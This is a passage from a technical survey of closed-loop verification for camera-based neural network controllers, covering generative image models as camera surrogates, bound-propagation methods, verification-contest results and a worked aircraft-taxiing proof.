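Published evaluations do only part of this test. Katz and colleagues compared the perception network's estimates on true and generated runway images and found similar scatter. If the latent variables moved the runway a long way, the scatter on the generated images would probably have been wider, but results pooled over many states give little information about the worst z at any one state. Akinwande and colleagues also plotted such estimates, but they fixed the GANs' latent variables at the centre, so their plots can't show the effect of z. Geng and colleagues varied z over a braking cell only 1 cm long and 0.01 m/s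 wide. The verifier's bounds on the GAN's pixels were much wider than those for the deterministic generator, even in the background, so z has a large effect on the bounds, but this doesn't show whether z makes the obstacle appear to move.

The risk of the second failure depends on how the data were collected. Katz and colleagues sampled positions and headings uniformly over their stretch of runway, so there is no obvious reason for a particular heading to occur with a particular dash. Simulated drives carry more risk because each state follows from the last. Akinwande and colleagues reduced that risk by letting the controller act on the true state. If it had acted on the images, glare might have delayed the braking, and the frames with a low sun would then have shown closer obstacles at higher speeds. With the true state as input, the car's path depends only on its starting position and speed.

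Even if the sun's altitude is independent of the state, the data may not contain every combination of the two. The 150 training drives supply 150 sun altitudes, but a region of the state space that only 2% of the drives pass through appears under about three of them. Counting frames in joint bins of distance, speed and altitude would expose such gaps. Independence itself can be tested by training a small model to predict the sun's altitude from the state. If the model does better than chance on drives it has not seen, the two are linked. Both checks work only for conditions that were recorded.

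### Why free latent variables have no fixed meaning

Machine-learning researchers call a representation disentangled if each of its variables controls one factor of variation, such as brightness, and leaves the others alone. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data alone cannot produce one. Their theorem applies to two or more independent latent variables. It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f of the latent space onto itself for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, although every component of f(z) depends on every component of z:

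∂f_i / ∂z_j ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j.

Take a generator with two standard normal inputs, where z₁ sets the brightness and z₂ the position of the dashes. Now define a second generator by

g′(u₁, u₂) = g( (u₁ + u₂)/√2, (u₁ − u₂)/√2 ).

If u₁ and u₂ are again independent standard normal variables, g′ produces the same images with the same frequencies as g. But changing u₁ alone now alters both the brightness and the dashes. Comparing generated images with real ones therefore cannot distinguish g from g′, however many images there are. The theorem also holds for uniform latent variables, including the taxiing generator's noise.

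Training may still produce a disentangled generator if the network's design or the data favour one. Locatello and colleagues tested how often this happens with variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few latent numbers and reconstruct it from them. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets, using six methods, six settings per method and 50 random seeds per setting. The seed and the setting mattered more than the method. The researchers found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without knowing the true factors. The longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the usual measures of disentanglement are not always consistent.

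### How far state labels help

A conditional generator is better placed than the theorem assumes, because its training data include the state. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) proves that if the generated data match the real data together with their labels, the labelled factors stay fixed when only the other inputs change, a property called consistency. Full disentanglement also requires the remaining factors to stay fixed when the labelled inputs change, and for this the remaining factors need supervision too.

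In a camera image generator, separation first requires consistency. If the generated images for state s have exactly the same distribution as real images taken in s, each of them could have come from s, so changing z cannot shift the runway. With exact labels from a simulator, a runway that shifts with z therefore indicates imperfect training.

If the labels are inexact, z will carry some information about position even after perfect training. Suppose someone labels photographs by hand and misjudges the position by up to 30 cm. The photographs with a given label then come from positions up to 30 cm to either side of the labeled one. A faithful generator reproduces all of these views, so z has to carry the difference in position. This loosens the bounds in the proof, though the extra width reflects real uncertainty about where the photographs were taken.

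State labels do not ensure that z has the same meaning in every state. The latent space could be rearranged by a different function f_s for each s, and g(s, f_s(z)) would match the data as well as g(s, z). The same z might then produce a dash at one heading and bare tarmac at another.

The rearrangement f_s does no harm if the proof uses the full latent box at every step, because it only reorders the images inside the box. If the box is smaller, f_s can move images in or out of it. The cut to ±0.8 may therefore drop different dash positions in different states, and nobody can say what lighting the braking proof covers with ±0.01. The same ambiguity is a problem for any proof that holds z constant to represent unchanging weather.

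Approximate labels can still do part of the job where exact ones are missing, as Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024), in *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, show for models that predict how a system will move from its images. They divide the latent vector into a physical part z_p, which should equal the state, and a visual part z_v for everything else. In one version, a single encoder computes both parts from the image I, and the loss is

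L = L_recon + λ ‖ z_p − μ ‖² + β KL( q(z_v | I) ‖ N(0, 1) ).

Here L_recon measures how badly the decoder reproduces the image, and μ is the average of 50 samples from an uncertain estimate of the state, such as a GPS receiver might supply. The last term penalises information in z_v, which discourages the encoder from storing the position there, since the decoder already receives it through z_p. But if z_p is slightly wrong, the decoder can reproduce the image accurately only if z_v contains a correction.

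Mao and colleagues warn that information may leak between attributes in this design. Their alternative first trains an autoencoder on images alone, then trains a second encoder to extract the state from the autoencoder's latent vector. The version with a discrete set of latent codes generally gave the most accurate states in their tests, which included a small racing car. Those tests measure how well z_p matches the state, but not how much information about the state is also in z_v, which a verifier would need to know.

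### A latent space without a separate state

In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) train a variational autoencoder on camera images from CARLA without giving it the state as input. The same eight latent variables therefore have to describe both the car's state, meaning its position and heading, and the scenery and light.

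The method labels each latent vector with the steering action for its image. For a range of actions, such as steering values from 0.02 to 0.2, it samples latent vectors with matching labels and keeps those within two standard deviations of the mean. The region to verify is the smallest convex shape that contains these vectors, slightly enlarged. The method then joins the decoder to the controller, and a verifier checks whether the controller's output stays within the intended range throughout the region.

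Parameshwaran and Wang measure straight-line distance in the latent space. In eight dimensions with equal spread, only 14% of a normal distribution lies within two standard deviations of its mean, compared with 95% in one dimension. They acknowledge that the region underestimates the true one. The region may also include images that belong elsewhere, because a point halfway between two left-hand bends might not decode to a left-hand bend. They assume that it does, but the training does not enforce this.

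For changes in brightness and motion blur, altered copies of the images are added to the training data, and a separate autoencoder is trained for each effect. Each altered image keeps the action label of the original, since blur does not change where the car should go.

This lets them test whether a controller steers left for images that call for steering left, as they intended. A closed-loop proof, however, needs the images that can occur in one cell of states. Their regions combine views from many positions that call for the same steering action, so a region does not identify a cell from which to propagate the dynamics.

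### What removing the latent variables gains

Geng and colleagues blame latent variables for loose proofs, because variables without a physical meaning get ranges that are too wide. To measure the effect, they followed their deterministic generator and a conditional GAN from the same ten starting boxes with the same verifier. The outcome is a bound on robustness, a number that is negative if a run violates the property and otherwise gives its margin. In the braking problem, the car must not hit the obstacle and must end up no more than 3.5 m from it, so the robustness of a run over T steps is

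ρ = min( min over t of d_t, 3.5 − d_T ).

The verifier returns an interval guaranteed to contain ρ for every run from the box. A wide interval is more likely to include zero, which leaves the verdict open. These are the average widths:

| Problem | GAN, with latent variables | Deterministic, without control loss | Deterministic, full design | GAN width relative to full design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
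| CartPole | 0.963 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 69 |
| MountainCar | 0.322 | 0.181 | 0.173 | 1.9 |
| Pendulum | 1.533 | 0.812 | 0.793 | 1.9 |
| Braking | 1.832 | 0.568 | 0.477 | 3.8 |

The upper end of the headline range of 1.9 to 69 comes from CartPole alone. On the other three problems, the intervals are two to four times narrower. Most of the improvement comes from replacing the GAN, since it appears even without the control loss.

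The latent variables z are probably the main source of the GAN's interval width, although the GAN also differs from the deterministic generator in its loss. On CartPole, the GAN's interval widths vary by only about 4% of their mean, even though the widest starting boxes are ten times as wide as the narrowest. The starting box therefore contributes little to the width. Verifying the same GAN with z fixed at zero would show how much z contributes.

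The comparison is less informative about cameras whose images can differ for the same state. Geng and colleagues define the camera as a function of the state alone, and CartPole, MountainCar and Pendulum draw the same picture whenever the relevant variables are the same. A latent variable therefore has nothing to represent, and any effect it has on the GAN's images is error. The test measures how much harm a latent variable does in a setting where it cannot help.

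If the light did vary, the deterministic generator would return one image per state, a compromise between the lighting conditions. Its intervals would still be narrow, but the controller's actions on real images might fall outside the action ranges used to compute them. A fairer test would use images recorded under changing light and report how often this happens, along with the interval widths. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their generator may struggle with large variations in lighting.

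### The sun's altitude as a latent variable

The colour braking generator of Akinwande and colleagues is also deterministic given the state and the sun's altitude, and its latent box covers altitudes from 0° to 90°. They cite *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (Peper and colleagues, 2025) as an argument for latent variables that have a physical meaning by construction.

The main benefit is that people can state and adjust what a proof covers. In a city at 50° north, the sun never climbs above about 63°, so a proof for a car that stays there could leave out higher sun altitudes. Free noise can't be restricted in this way. Verification also remains feasible over the full range of sun altitudes. Akinwande and colleagues have so far resolved over 80% of the cells in this version of the problem, some as safe and some as unsafe.

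A grounded latent covers only what someone chose to record, which here excludes rain, cloud and the compass direction of the sun. If one of these had varied in the training images, regression would have averaged it out, as it does with the unrecorded dashes on the runway.

FiLM, the scaling and shifting of whole channels, brings in the sun's altitude only near the end of the network. The complete final stage is

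g(s, z) = tanh( FiLM( Conv( FiLM( h(s); z ) ); z ) ),

where h(s) is a stack of eight feature grids computed from the state alone, Conv is a convolution, and tanh limits pixel values to between −1 (black) and 1 (white).

Shadows are a difficult case for a design that leaves geometry to the state, because they belong to the lighting but have a shape and a position. The shadow of a stopped car 1.5 m tall shrinks from 8.5 m to 1.5 m as the sun climbs from 10° to 45°. Whether FiLM can draw this follows from the formula. Since FiLM's scale and shift are both linear in z plus a constant, the value at pixel x for a given state reduces to

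tanh( (a + bz)(U(x) + V(x) z) + c + ez ).

U and V are two pictures that do not depend on the sun, and a, b, c and e are the same for every pixel of a colour. As the sun rises, the expression inside tanh can change direction at most once.

That is enough to produce a simple moving shadow. A patch of road behind the car goes from shade to sunlight once, when the sun reaches an altitude A(x) that depends on the patch's distance from the car. With a = 1, b = c = e = 0, V(x) = k and U(x) = −kA(x), the pixel value becomes tanh( k(z − A(x)) ). For large k, the pixel is almost black while the sun is below A(x) and almost white when it is above, so the edge of the shadow moves across the picture as z changes.

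Real shadows on tarmac are harder to draw this way, because tanh levels off only near black and white. Shaded and sunlit tarmac are both grey, and tanh is nearly a straight line between them, so the pixel brightens gradually when it should jump. If the jump comes halfway through the range of altitudes, even the best-fitting straight line has a root mean square error of a quarter of the jump. The generator would tend to draw soft shadows that fade in place, but a real shadow has a sharp edge, which a perception network might well mistake for the bottom of the car. Akinwande and colleagues do not report how the generator's shadows behave.

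The same formula allows z to move the obstacle's edge. Scaling and shifting each channel makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, so a grounded latent still needs the fixed-state test.

FiLM at the end of the network would not suffice for the taxiing aircraft. Changing the latent variable for distance along 200 metres of runway has to move several dashes past the same pixel, so that the pixel turns from dark to light and back more than once. This variable would have to enter the network earlier, alongside the state, where the design does even less to prevent it from also moving the runway in the image.

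## How a cell of states becomes a set of images and a range of actions

Given a latent box Z, every cell X of states has a definite set of images,

g(X, Z) = { g(s, z) : s in X and z in Z }.

The proof uses these images only to bound the actions the controller C might take. The bounds can be the smallest and largest values of C(g(s, z)) over the cell and the latent box, or the ends of a slightly wider interval guaranteed to contain them.

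### Why nobody writes the image set out

The taxiing generator has two state inputs and two latent inputs, so its images for one cell form a surface of at most four dimensions in the 128-dimensional pixel space. The surface has no volume, and changing a few pixels at random almost always moves an image off it. A box around the surface therefore consists almost entirely of images that the generator never produces.

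The surface is also curved. Suppose the generator draws a white line in pixel column 3 for one state and in column 5 for another. For a state halfway between them, it draws the line in column 4. The average of the first two pictures instead has half-bright lines in columns 3 and 5 and nothing in column 4. Any convex set (one that contains the line segment between any two of its points) that includes the first two pictures must also include this average. Smaller cells reduce the problem because a small piece of a curved surface is nearly flat.

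The images produced by a generator made of ReLU units form a surface of flat pieces joined at creases, which can in principle be described exactly. But the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of units, and the distilled taxiing generator has 1,024 hidden units.

A verifier can bound the controller's actions without an explicit description of the set of images. It starts with the ranges of the generator's inputs and carries bounds through the generator and then the controller in one calculation. Bounding each pixel first and then giving the controller a box of pixel values would also be sound, but it loses information that the joint calculation can keep.

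### A camera with two pixels

Take a generator that draws just two pixels. Its state p moves a bright mark from the right pixel to the left, and its latent variable z adds the same amount of light to both:

g(p, z) = (o₁, o₂) = (p + z, 1 − p + z).

The controller returns o₁ − o₂. Let p range over [0, 0.2] and z over [−0.1, 0.1], and ignore the fact that some pixel values fall slightly outside the usual range of 0 to 1. The light cancels in the subtraction,

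(p + z) − (1 − p + z) = 2p − 1,

so the true range of actions is [−1, −0.6].

Bounding the pixels separately puts the left pixel in [−0.1, 0.3] and the right pixel in [0.7, 1.1]. Their difference then lies between −0.1 − 1.1 = −1.2 and 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. This range is correct but twice as wide as it should be. Its lower end comes from an image with −0.1 on the left and 1.1 on the right. No single setting of the light produces this image, because the left value requires z = −0.1 and the right value requires z = 0.1.

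A verifier that stores each pixel as a linear formula in p and z can subtract the formulas before computing any numbers. The two z terms cancel, so the verifier recovers [−1, −0.6] exactly. The methods below differ mainly in how much of this kind of dependence they keep.

### Four ways to carry bounds through a network

Linear formulas are exact as long as the network is linear. To see what happens at a ReLU unit, let the generator clip the left pixel at zero, since no pixel can be darker than black:

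o₁ = max(0, x), with x = p + z.

(The example omits clipping the right pixel at white, which would work the same way.) The true range of o₁ − o₂ is still [−1, −0.6]. Because x runs from −0.1 to 0.3, the unit is off for some inputs and on for others. Most methods lose precision at such units, which are called unstable.

**Interval bounds** store a lowest and highest value for each unit. A layer y = Wx + b maps the centre c of the interval to Wc + b and its half-width r to |W| r, where |W| is W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. In the example, the left pixel lies in [0, 0.3] and the action in [−1.1, −0.4].

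A zonotope represents each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. Here p = 0.1 + 0.1ε₁ and z = 0.1ε₂. The method carries these expressions through linear layers exactly. At an unstable ReLU, it replaces max(0, x) with a band that contains it, from 0.75x to 0.75x + 0.075, and adds a new variable ε₃ for the position within the band. The action then lies in [−1.025, −0.55].

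**Linear relaxation** encloses each unit between two straight lines that need not be parallel. For an input between l < 0 and u > 0,

αx ≤ max(0, x) ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l),

where α may be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line is the same as the top of the zonotope's band, and α = 1 gives the best lower line here. The range of actions becomes [−1, −0.55]. With α = 0 the lower end would fall to −1.1, so the choice matters. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the contest winner α,β-CROWN tunes these slopes by gradient ascent.

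**Star sets** describe the possible values with linear constraints and compute each bound by solving a linear programme. They keep both o₁ ≥ 0 and o₁ ≥ x, whereas linear relaxation keeps only one lower line. Keeping both makes no difference with a single unstable unit, so the result is again [−1, −0.55], but it can with many units. An exact version splits the set in two at every unstable unit and computes the true range, but each round of splitting can double the number of sets.

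| Method | Range of actions with the clipped pixel | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | [−1.1, −0.4] | 0.7 |
| Zonotope | [−1.025, −0.55] | 0.475 |
| Linear relaxation, best slope | [−1, −0.55] | 0.45 |
| Star set, approximate | [−1, −0.55] | 0.45 |
| Star set, exact | [−1, −0.6] | 0.4 |

### Why few inputs make linear relaxation cheap

CROWN, the best-known form of linear relaxation, works backwards through the network. It starts with the action as a linear function of the last hidden layer, substitutes the lines for that layer, and repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs are left. The lines around a unit depend on the unit's range [l, u], which must first be found with another backward pass starting from that unit.

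Geng and colleagues' deterministic generator and the controller that follows it have about 40,000 units that need such a range, based on their layer sizes, including 9,216 pixels. The researchers therefore use a mixed mode of the auto_LiRPA software library. It computes the intermediate ranges in a forward pass, where each unit is bounded above and below by its own linear functions of the inputs, and uses a backward pass only for the action's range.

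This works well because the joint network has only two inputs, so each linear function has two coefficients and a constant. If the verifier analysed the controller alone, each function would need 9,216 coefficients, one for each pixel.

### Splitting the inputs

When the bounds are too wide, a verifier can split the input box and bound each part separately. In the clipped example, splitting the range of p at 0.1 gives the true range of actions, [−1, −0.6]. For p ≥ 0.1, x is never negative, so the unit is always on and the action's exact range is [−0.8, −0.6]. For p ≤ 0.1, linear relaxation gives [−1, −0.733]. Splitting the range of z at zero instead takes the same amount of computation but lowers the upper bound only from −0.55 to −0.567.

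Branch and bound uses such splits to search for the smallest action. The verifier computes a lower bound on the action for every part of the box and runs the network at a few points to find actions that certainly occur. It discards any part whose lower bound exceeds the smallest action found so far and splits the others. The search ends when the lowest remaining bound is close enough to the smallest action found.

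Katz and colleagues combined this search with a modified version of DeepZ, a zonotope method, and ran it until the steering angle was correct to within 10⁻⁴. Each of their 16,384 cells needs one search for the smallest angle and one for the largest. They searched over the weighted sum −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂, where p̂ and θ̂ are the controller's estimates of crosstrack position and heading error. Bounding the two estimates separately and adding the results would have widened the range, for the same reason as with the two pixels. At this tolerance, each cell's steering range is practically exact, so any looseness left in their proof must come mostly from later steps.

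The taxiing network has only four inputs, so splitting them is practical. Verifiers for networks with many inputs often split on ReLU units instead, treating the "on" and "off" cases separately. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the PyRAT team says its verifier splits inputs on small problems and ReLU units on larger ones. Akinwande and colleagues divide most braking cells into at most 6 by 6 smaller ones, and for their colour generator they also split on units.

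### What tighter bounds cost

Geng and colleagues compared four methods of bounding their deterministic generator and the controller, keeping everything else the same. They used ten starting boxes per problem and followed each for 20 steps without splitting. The widths below are for the interval guaranteed to contain the robustness, averaged over the boxes, and the times are in seconds per box. "Mixed" is the forward and backward mode of auto_LiRPA, and StarV is a tool that uses approximate star sets.

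| Problem | Intervals | Mixed | CROWN | StarV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, width | 0.695 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| CartPole, seconds | 0.07 | 0.81 | 53 | 894 |
| MountainCar, width | 0.315 | 0.171 | 0.143 | 0.161 |
| MountainCar, seconds | 0.08 | 1.11 | 71 | 767 |
| Pendulum, width | 1.533 | 0.847 | 0.545 | 0.571 |
| Pendulum, seconds | 0.10 | 1.07 | 74 | 373 |
| Braking, width | 1.960 | 0.624 | 0.231 | 0.205 |
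| Braking, seconds | 0.13 | 1.85 | 98 | 149 |

The mixed mode takes 11 to 14 times as long as intervals and narrows the result by a factor of 1.8 to 53. CROWN takes 53 to 70 times as long as the mixed mode and narrows the result further, but by a much smaller factor. Its largest gain is on braking, where the width falls from 0.624 to 0.231. StarV takes up to 15 minutes per box and is clearly tighter than CROWN only on braking. It is slightly looser on MountainCar and Pendulum, so star sets do not always give the tightest bounds.

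The gap between intervals and the other methods may be larger than the table shows. The controller's last layer limits the action to a fixed range, so bounds that already cover the whole range cannot get wider. This may explain why intervals on Pendulum give the same average width, 1.533, as the much looser GAN did in the earlier comparison.

A faster method can analyse more and smaller boxes in the same time. In the time CROWN takes for one run on braking, the mixed mode can analyse 52 boxes, enough to divide a two-dimensional starting box 7 by 7. Geng and colleagues chose the mixed mode for this reason.

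Small boxes don't always make up for a loose method. In a MountainCar test with a 400-second limit, there was time for 29,125 runs with intervals and only 3,837 with the mixed mode, yet intervals left 27.5% of the starting states undecided, compared with 0.9% for the mixed mode. On Pendulum, 68,437 runs with intervals didn't decide any of the starting states.

### How much of the looseness comes from the images

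A reachable set can be too large because of loose bounds on the networks or because of the way the proof handles the dynamics. To separate the two, Geng and colleagues computed three versions of the reachable sets for each starting box. For the first they simulated 4,096 runs and treated the region these covered as the true set. The second used nearly exact action ranges, found by trying a dense grid of inputs, so that only the dynamics added looseness. The third was the usual calculation with the mixed mode. If W is the average width of the sets, the share of the excess caused by the networks is

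η = (W_mixed − W_dynamics) / (W_mixed − W_true).

| Width of the starting box | CartPole | MountainCar | Pendulum | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the initial range | 36% | 38% | 46% | 62% |
| 3% | 68% | 92% | 80% | 84% |
| 10% | 96% | 89% | 83% | 84% |

The networks cause 36–62% of the excess on the smallest boxes and 83–96% on the largest. A rough count explains most of the increase. When a box shrinks to a tenth of its width, the input range of each ReLU unit and the gap between the lines around an unstable unit also shrink to about a tenth. Fewer ranges include zero, so about a tenth as many units are unstable. The networks' error therefore falls roughly a hundredfold, while the error from handling the dynamics with intervals falls only about tenfold.

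These percentages are rough, because each comes from three or four boxes and the spread is wide, at 35 percentage points for the smallest braking boxes. They also depend on the method, since CROWN's tighter bounds would reduce the networks' share. Geng and colleagues call that share the vision part, but it includes the controller as well as the generator, so it does not show how much a better generator alone would help.

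The excess can be small even when the share is high. On CartPole, MountainCar and braking, the dynamics alone widened the simulated sets by median factors of 1.01 to 1.47, and the full calculation widened them by factors of 1.03 to 7.8. Where the full calculation widened them by only 1.03, improving either part would gain little. On Pendulum, the dynamics alone widened the sets by a factor of 4.6, so better bounds on the networks could not have made them tight.

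### Layers that are easy to bound

Dense layers, convolutions and transposed convolutions all compute weighted sums with fixed weights. Zonotopes and linear formulas pass through them without any loss.

The same is true of batch normalisation once training is over. This layer rescales each channel of an image by

y = γ (x − μ) / σ + β,

where μ and σ are averages recorded during training. They are constants by the time anyone verifies the network, so the layer is linear.

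The bounds are exact for stable ReLU units. For an unstable unit, the upper line is at most −ul / (u − l) above the true output, which is 0.075 in the two-pixel example. Tanh and sigmoid, which often limit pixel values or actions, also fit between two lines. These lines are close to the curve when the input range is short or lies where the curve has levelled off.

### Products and layer normalisation

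The FiLM layers in the colour braking generator multiply a feature, which depends on the state, by a factor that depends on the sun's altitude. A product of two varying quantities is not linear in both together. Akinwande and colleagues bound it with the McCormick relaxation, which encloses the product between planes. For x in [x₁, x₂] and y in [y₁, y₂], the lower planes are

xy ≥ x₁y + y₁x − x₁y₁ and xy ≥ x₂y + y₂x − x₂y₂,

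and the upper planes are

xy ≤ x₂y + y₁x − x₂y₁ and xy ≤ x₁y + y₂x − x₁y₂.

The largest error is (x₂ − x₁)(y₂ − y₁) / 4. The error is zero if either quantity is fixed, and for a given cell, halving the range of sun altitudes halves it. The generator applies FiLM only twice, near its end, so the errors pass through few further products.

Layer normalisation looks almost the same as batch normalisation, but it computes μ and σ afresh from the values it receives. The verifier then has to bound a division in which the top and bottom depend on the same inputs. Take a layer with only two values, a in [0.8, 1.2] and b in [−0.2, 0.2], and leave out the rescaling and the small constant that prevents division by zero. Since a is always larger than b, the first output is

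(a − (a + b)/2) / ((a − b)/2) = 1

for every possible input. But if the verifier bounds the top and bottom separately, each lies in [0.3, 0.7], and the quotient ranges from 0.43 to 2.33. As with the two pixels, the excess comes from combining values that cannot occur together.

For this reason, Akinwande and colleagues use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation in their generator. Kaulen and colleagues describe a contest benchmark for vision transformers that makes the same substitution in networks that normally use layer normalisation. Such changes are easy to make before training but harder to justify when the controller already exists, because a proof about the altered network doesn't apply to the original.

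### Attention

Attention layers, the main component of transformers, combine several of these difficulties. The layer divides an image into patches and computes three vectors for each patch i: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The output for the patch is

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √m) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √m),

where m is the length of the key vectors. The query and key both vary with the input, so their product needs a relaxation. The exponential and the division need further ones, and the result then multiplies another varying quantity, vⱼ. Every patch affects every other, so looseness at one place in the image spreads to all of it.

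Akinwande and colleagues measured the effect by giving the colour braking system three different perception networks. Each network's run had 10 hours on a graphics processor and began with the same block of 100 cells, covering distances from 10.8 to 16.8 m and speeds from 8.7 to 11.7 m/s. Any run that completed the block continued with other undecided cells.

| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Minutes per proved cell | Distance error |
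|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 4.9 | 0.384 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 10.8 | 0.383 m |
| Attention, original size | 1.73 million | 10 | 58 | 0.166 m |

The first two networks have similar sizes and nearly the same accuracy, so the difference between 120 and 55 cells is mostly due to attention. The difference probably understates attention's effect, because the procedure takes cells with the largest safety margin first. With the convolutional network, it went on to harder cells that it never reached with the small attention network.

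The largest network is more than twice as accurate as the others but takes about 12 times as long per proved cell as the convolutional one. The extra accuracy presumably helps the real car, but a developer who needs a proof has a reason to choose the less accurate convolutional network. Akinwande and colleagues used the convolutional network for their main colour result, where the original benchmark uses an attention network.

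Complicated layers also make mistakes in the verifier itself more likely. A footnote in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) describes a fault in the competition version of the verifier Marabou. On vision transformers, the optimisation program that Marabou relied on could report that no counterexample existed when the developers expected one.

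### How current verifiers do on generators

The yearly verification contest has included conditional GANs since 2023. In its benchmark, an image generator for a braking task takes a distance and four latent variables and produces an image. A discriminator then returns a realism score and an estimate of the distance shown in the image. Each query sets small ranges for the distance and the latent variables. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays within a slightly larger range around the requested distance, or find inputs for which it does not.

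This is similar to the fixed-state test for separation, and a counterexample is ambiguous in the same way, because the error may be in either the generator or the discriminator.

The networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters and produce images of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. Some are convolutional and some are vision transformers. Kaulen and colleagues report that in the 2025 contest, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT each answered all 21 queries, proving nine and finding counterexamples for the other 12.

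Ladner and colleagues report slightly lower scores for 2026. α,β-CROWN and a new tool, vibecheck, each answered 20 of the 21 queries, PyRAT answered 19, and NeuralSAT answered 16. The benchmark was renamed for 2026, so the queries may have changed, and the lower scores don't necessarily mean the tools got worse. Doug Webbe and Stanley Bak built vibecheck in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, and it came second overall.

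Another benchmark uses the taxiing network of Katz and colleagues, with its generator and controller joined. For each query, a tool must determine whether the output stays within a given margin of a linear formula in the inputs. Nine tools answered all 60 queries correctly in 2026. One of them, SobolBox, relies on sampling, so its positive answers are not proofs. For the other eight, a four-input network of this size is no longer difficult.

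The contest also includes two small vision transformers that take ordinary images as input, and each pixel may change by 1/255. In 2026 the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. This result does not yet show that attention has become easy to verify. The benchmark's designers had removed most queries with known counterexamples, so it is poorly suited to catching false proofs, and the contest penalised seven of ACT's answers on a different benchmark as incorrect.

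A contest query is much easier than a closed-loop proof. Its input ranges are small, it doesn't depend on other queries, and the time limits for the GAN benchmark average 17 minutes per query. A closed-loop proof needs bounds for thousands of cells, often over hundreds of steps, and looser bounds at one step lead to larger sets at the next.

Nearly all of these methods also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although computers round their results. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding. Akinwande and colleagues compute their bounds with 32-bit numbers and use 64 bits for the final comparisons, but they do not claim soundness against rounding errors inside the bounding library. Such errors are usually tiny compared with the width of a braking cell, but a strict proof would have to include them.

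### The size of the generators

Most of the generators in closed-loop proofs have fewer than half a million parameters, which is small for an image generator. The colour braking GAN is larger and uses attention. When Akinwande and colleagues tried to verify it with the controller at 20 decisions a second, the problem did not fit in the memory of an H100 graphics processor. Cai and colleagues had obtained results for most of a simpler version with 10 decisions a second, which took roughly 3,600 hours of graphics-processor time. Whether a proof is feasible depends on the kinds of layer, the width of the input ranges and the number of steps as well as the parameter count, since contest tools answer single queries about much larger networks.

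Developers run tests in learned driving simulators, often called world models, which generate the views a car would see as it moves. Akinwande and colleagues cite work in which failures found in a world model also occurred in the real system. Testing only requires running the model on one input at a time, so attention and layer normalisation cause no special difficulty, and the model can be far larger than a verifier could handle.

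## The first closed-loop proof: an aircraft kept on the runway

A range of steering angles for one cell covers only a single decision. Katz and colleagues combined the ranges for all 16,384 cells into a proof about whole taxi runs, which establishes whether the aircraft stays on the runway and whether it settles near the centre.

An earlier form of the controller had already done well in simulation. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) reports 400 runs under four kinds of cloud cover, starting up to 5 m from the centreline and up to 20° off the runway's heading. After 20 seconds every aircraft was within about a metre of the centreline, with a heading error below 2°. The paper also reports the search for harmful pixel noise mentioned earlier. Changing each pixel by at most 0.028, on a scale from 0 to 1,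 could steer an aircraft from near the centre off the runway in 26 steps. With a limit of 0.027, the search found no failure.

### Which cells can follow which

The grid covers crosstrack positions p from −11 to 11 m and heading errors θ from −30° to 30°. For each cell, the verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angles, φ_min and φ_max, over all states in the cell and the whole latent box. The dynamics then map the cell and these two angles to a box of possible next states.

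This step needs no verifier. In the range of angles that matters, sine and tangent both increase, so a larger p, θ or φ can never lead to a smaller next p or θ. The extreme next states therefore come from the extreme corners:

p_min + vΔt sin θ_min ≤ p′ ≤ p_max + vΔt sin θ_max

θ_min + (v/L)Δt tan φ_min ≤ θ′ ≤ θ_max + (v/L)Δt tan φ_max

The cells that this box touches are the successors of the original cell c, written succ(c). From any state in c, with any permitted latent values, the surrogate system moves to a state in one of these successors. However, succ(c) can also include cells that no state in c leads to.

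The length of a time step matters more than is apparent from the formulas. In the version Cai and colleagues analyse, the state advances every 0.05 s. At a heading error of 10°, the aircraft drifts sideways by only 4 cm in that time, while a cell is 17 cm wide. A steering angle of −4.5° turns it by 0.23°, about half the height of a cell. For most cells on the runway, the box of next states would still overlap the cell it came from. Each of these cells would be its own successor, so once it entered the reachable set, it could never leave.

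Cai and colleagues therefore follow the loop one control period at a time, with each period made up of 20 updates at the same steering angle. Each update preserves the order of the corners, so 20 updates in a row do too. Bounding one second of motion takes two short simulations, one from the lowest corner and one from the highest.

### One cell worked out by hand

In the cell with p between 0 and 0.17 m and θ between 9.84° and 10.31°, the aircraft is almost on the centreline but points about ten degrees away from it. With perfect estimates of position and heading, the steering rule φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ gives angles between −4.67° and −4.33°. The perception network makes errors, and the latent variables change the image, so the true range is wider. Katz and colleagues do not publish the range for any single cell, so this example uses an assumed range of −5° to −4°.

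| | Start | Steering angle | After one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest corner | p = 0, θ = 9.84° | −5° | p = 0.65 m, θ = 4.83° |
| Highest corner | p = 0.17 m, θ = 10.31° | −4° | p = 0.90 m, θ = 6.31° |

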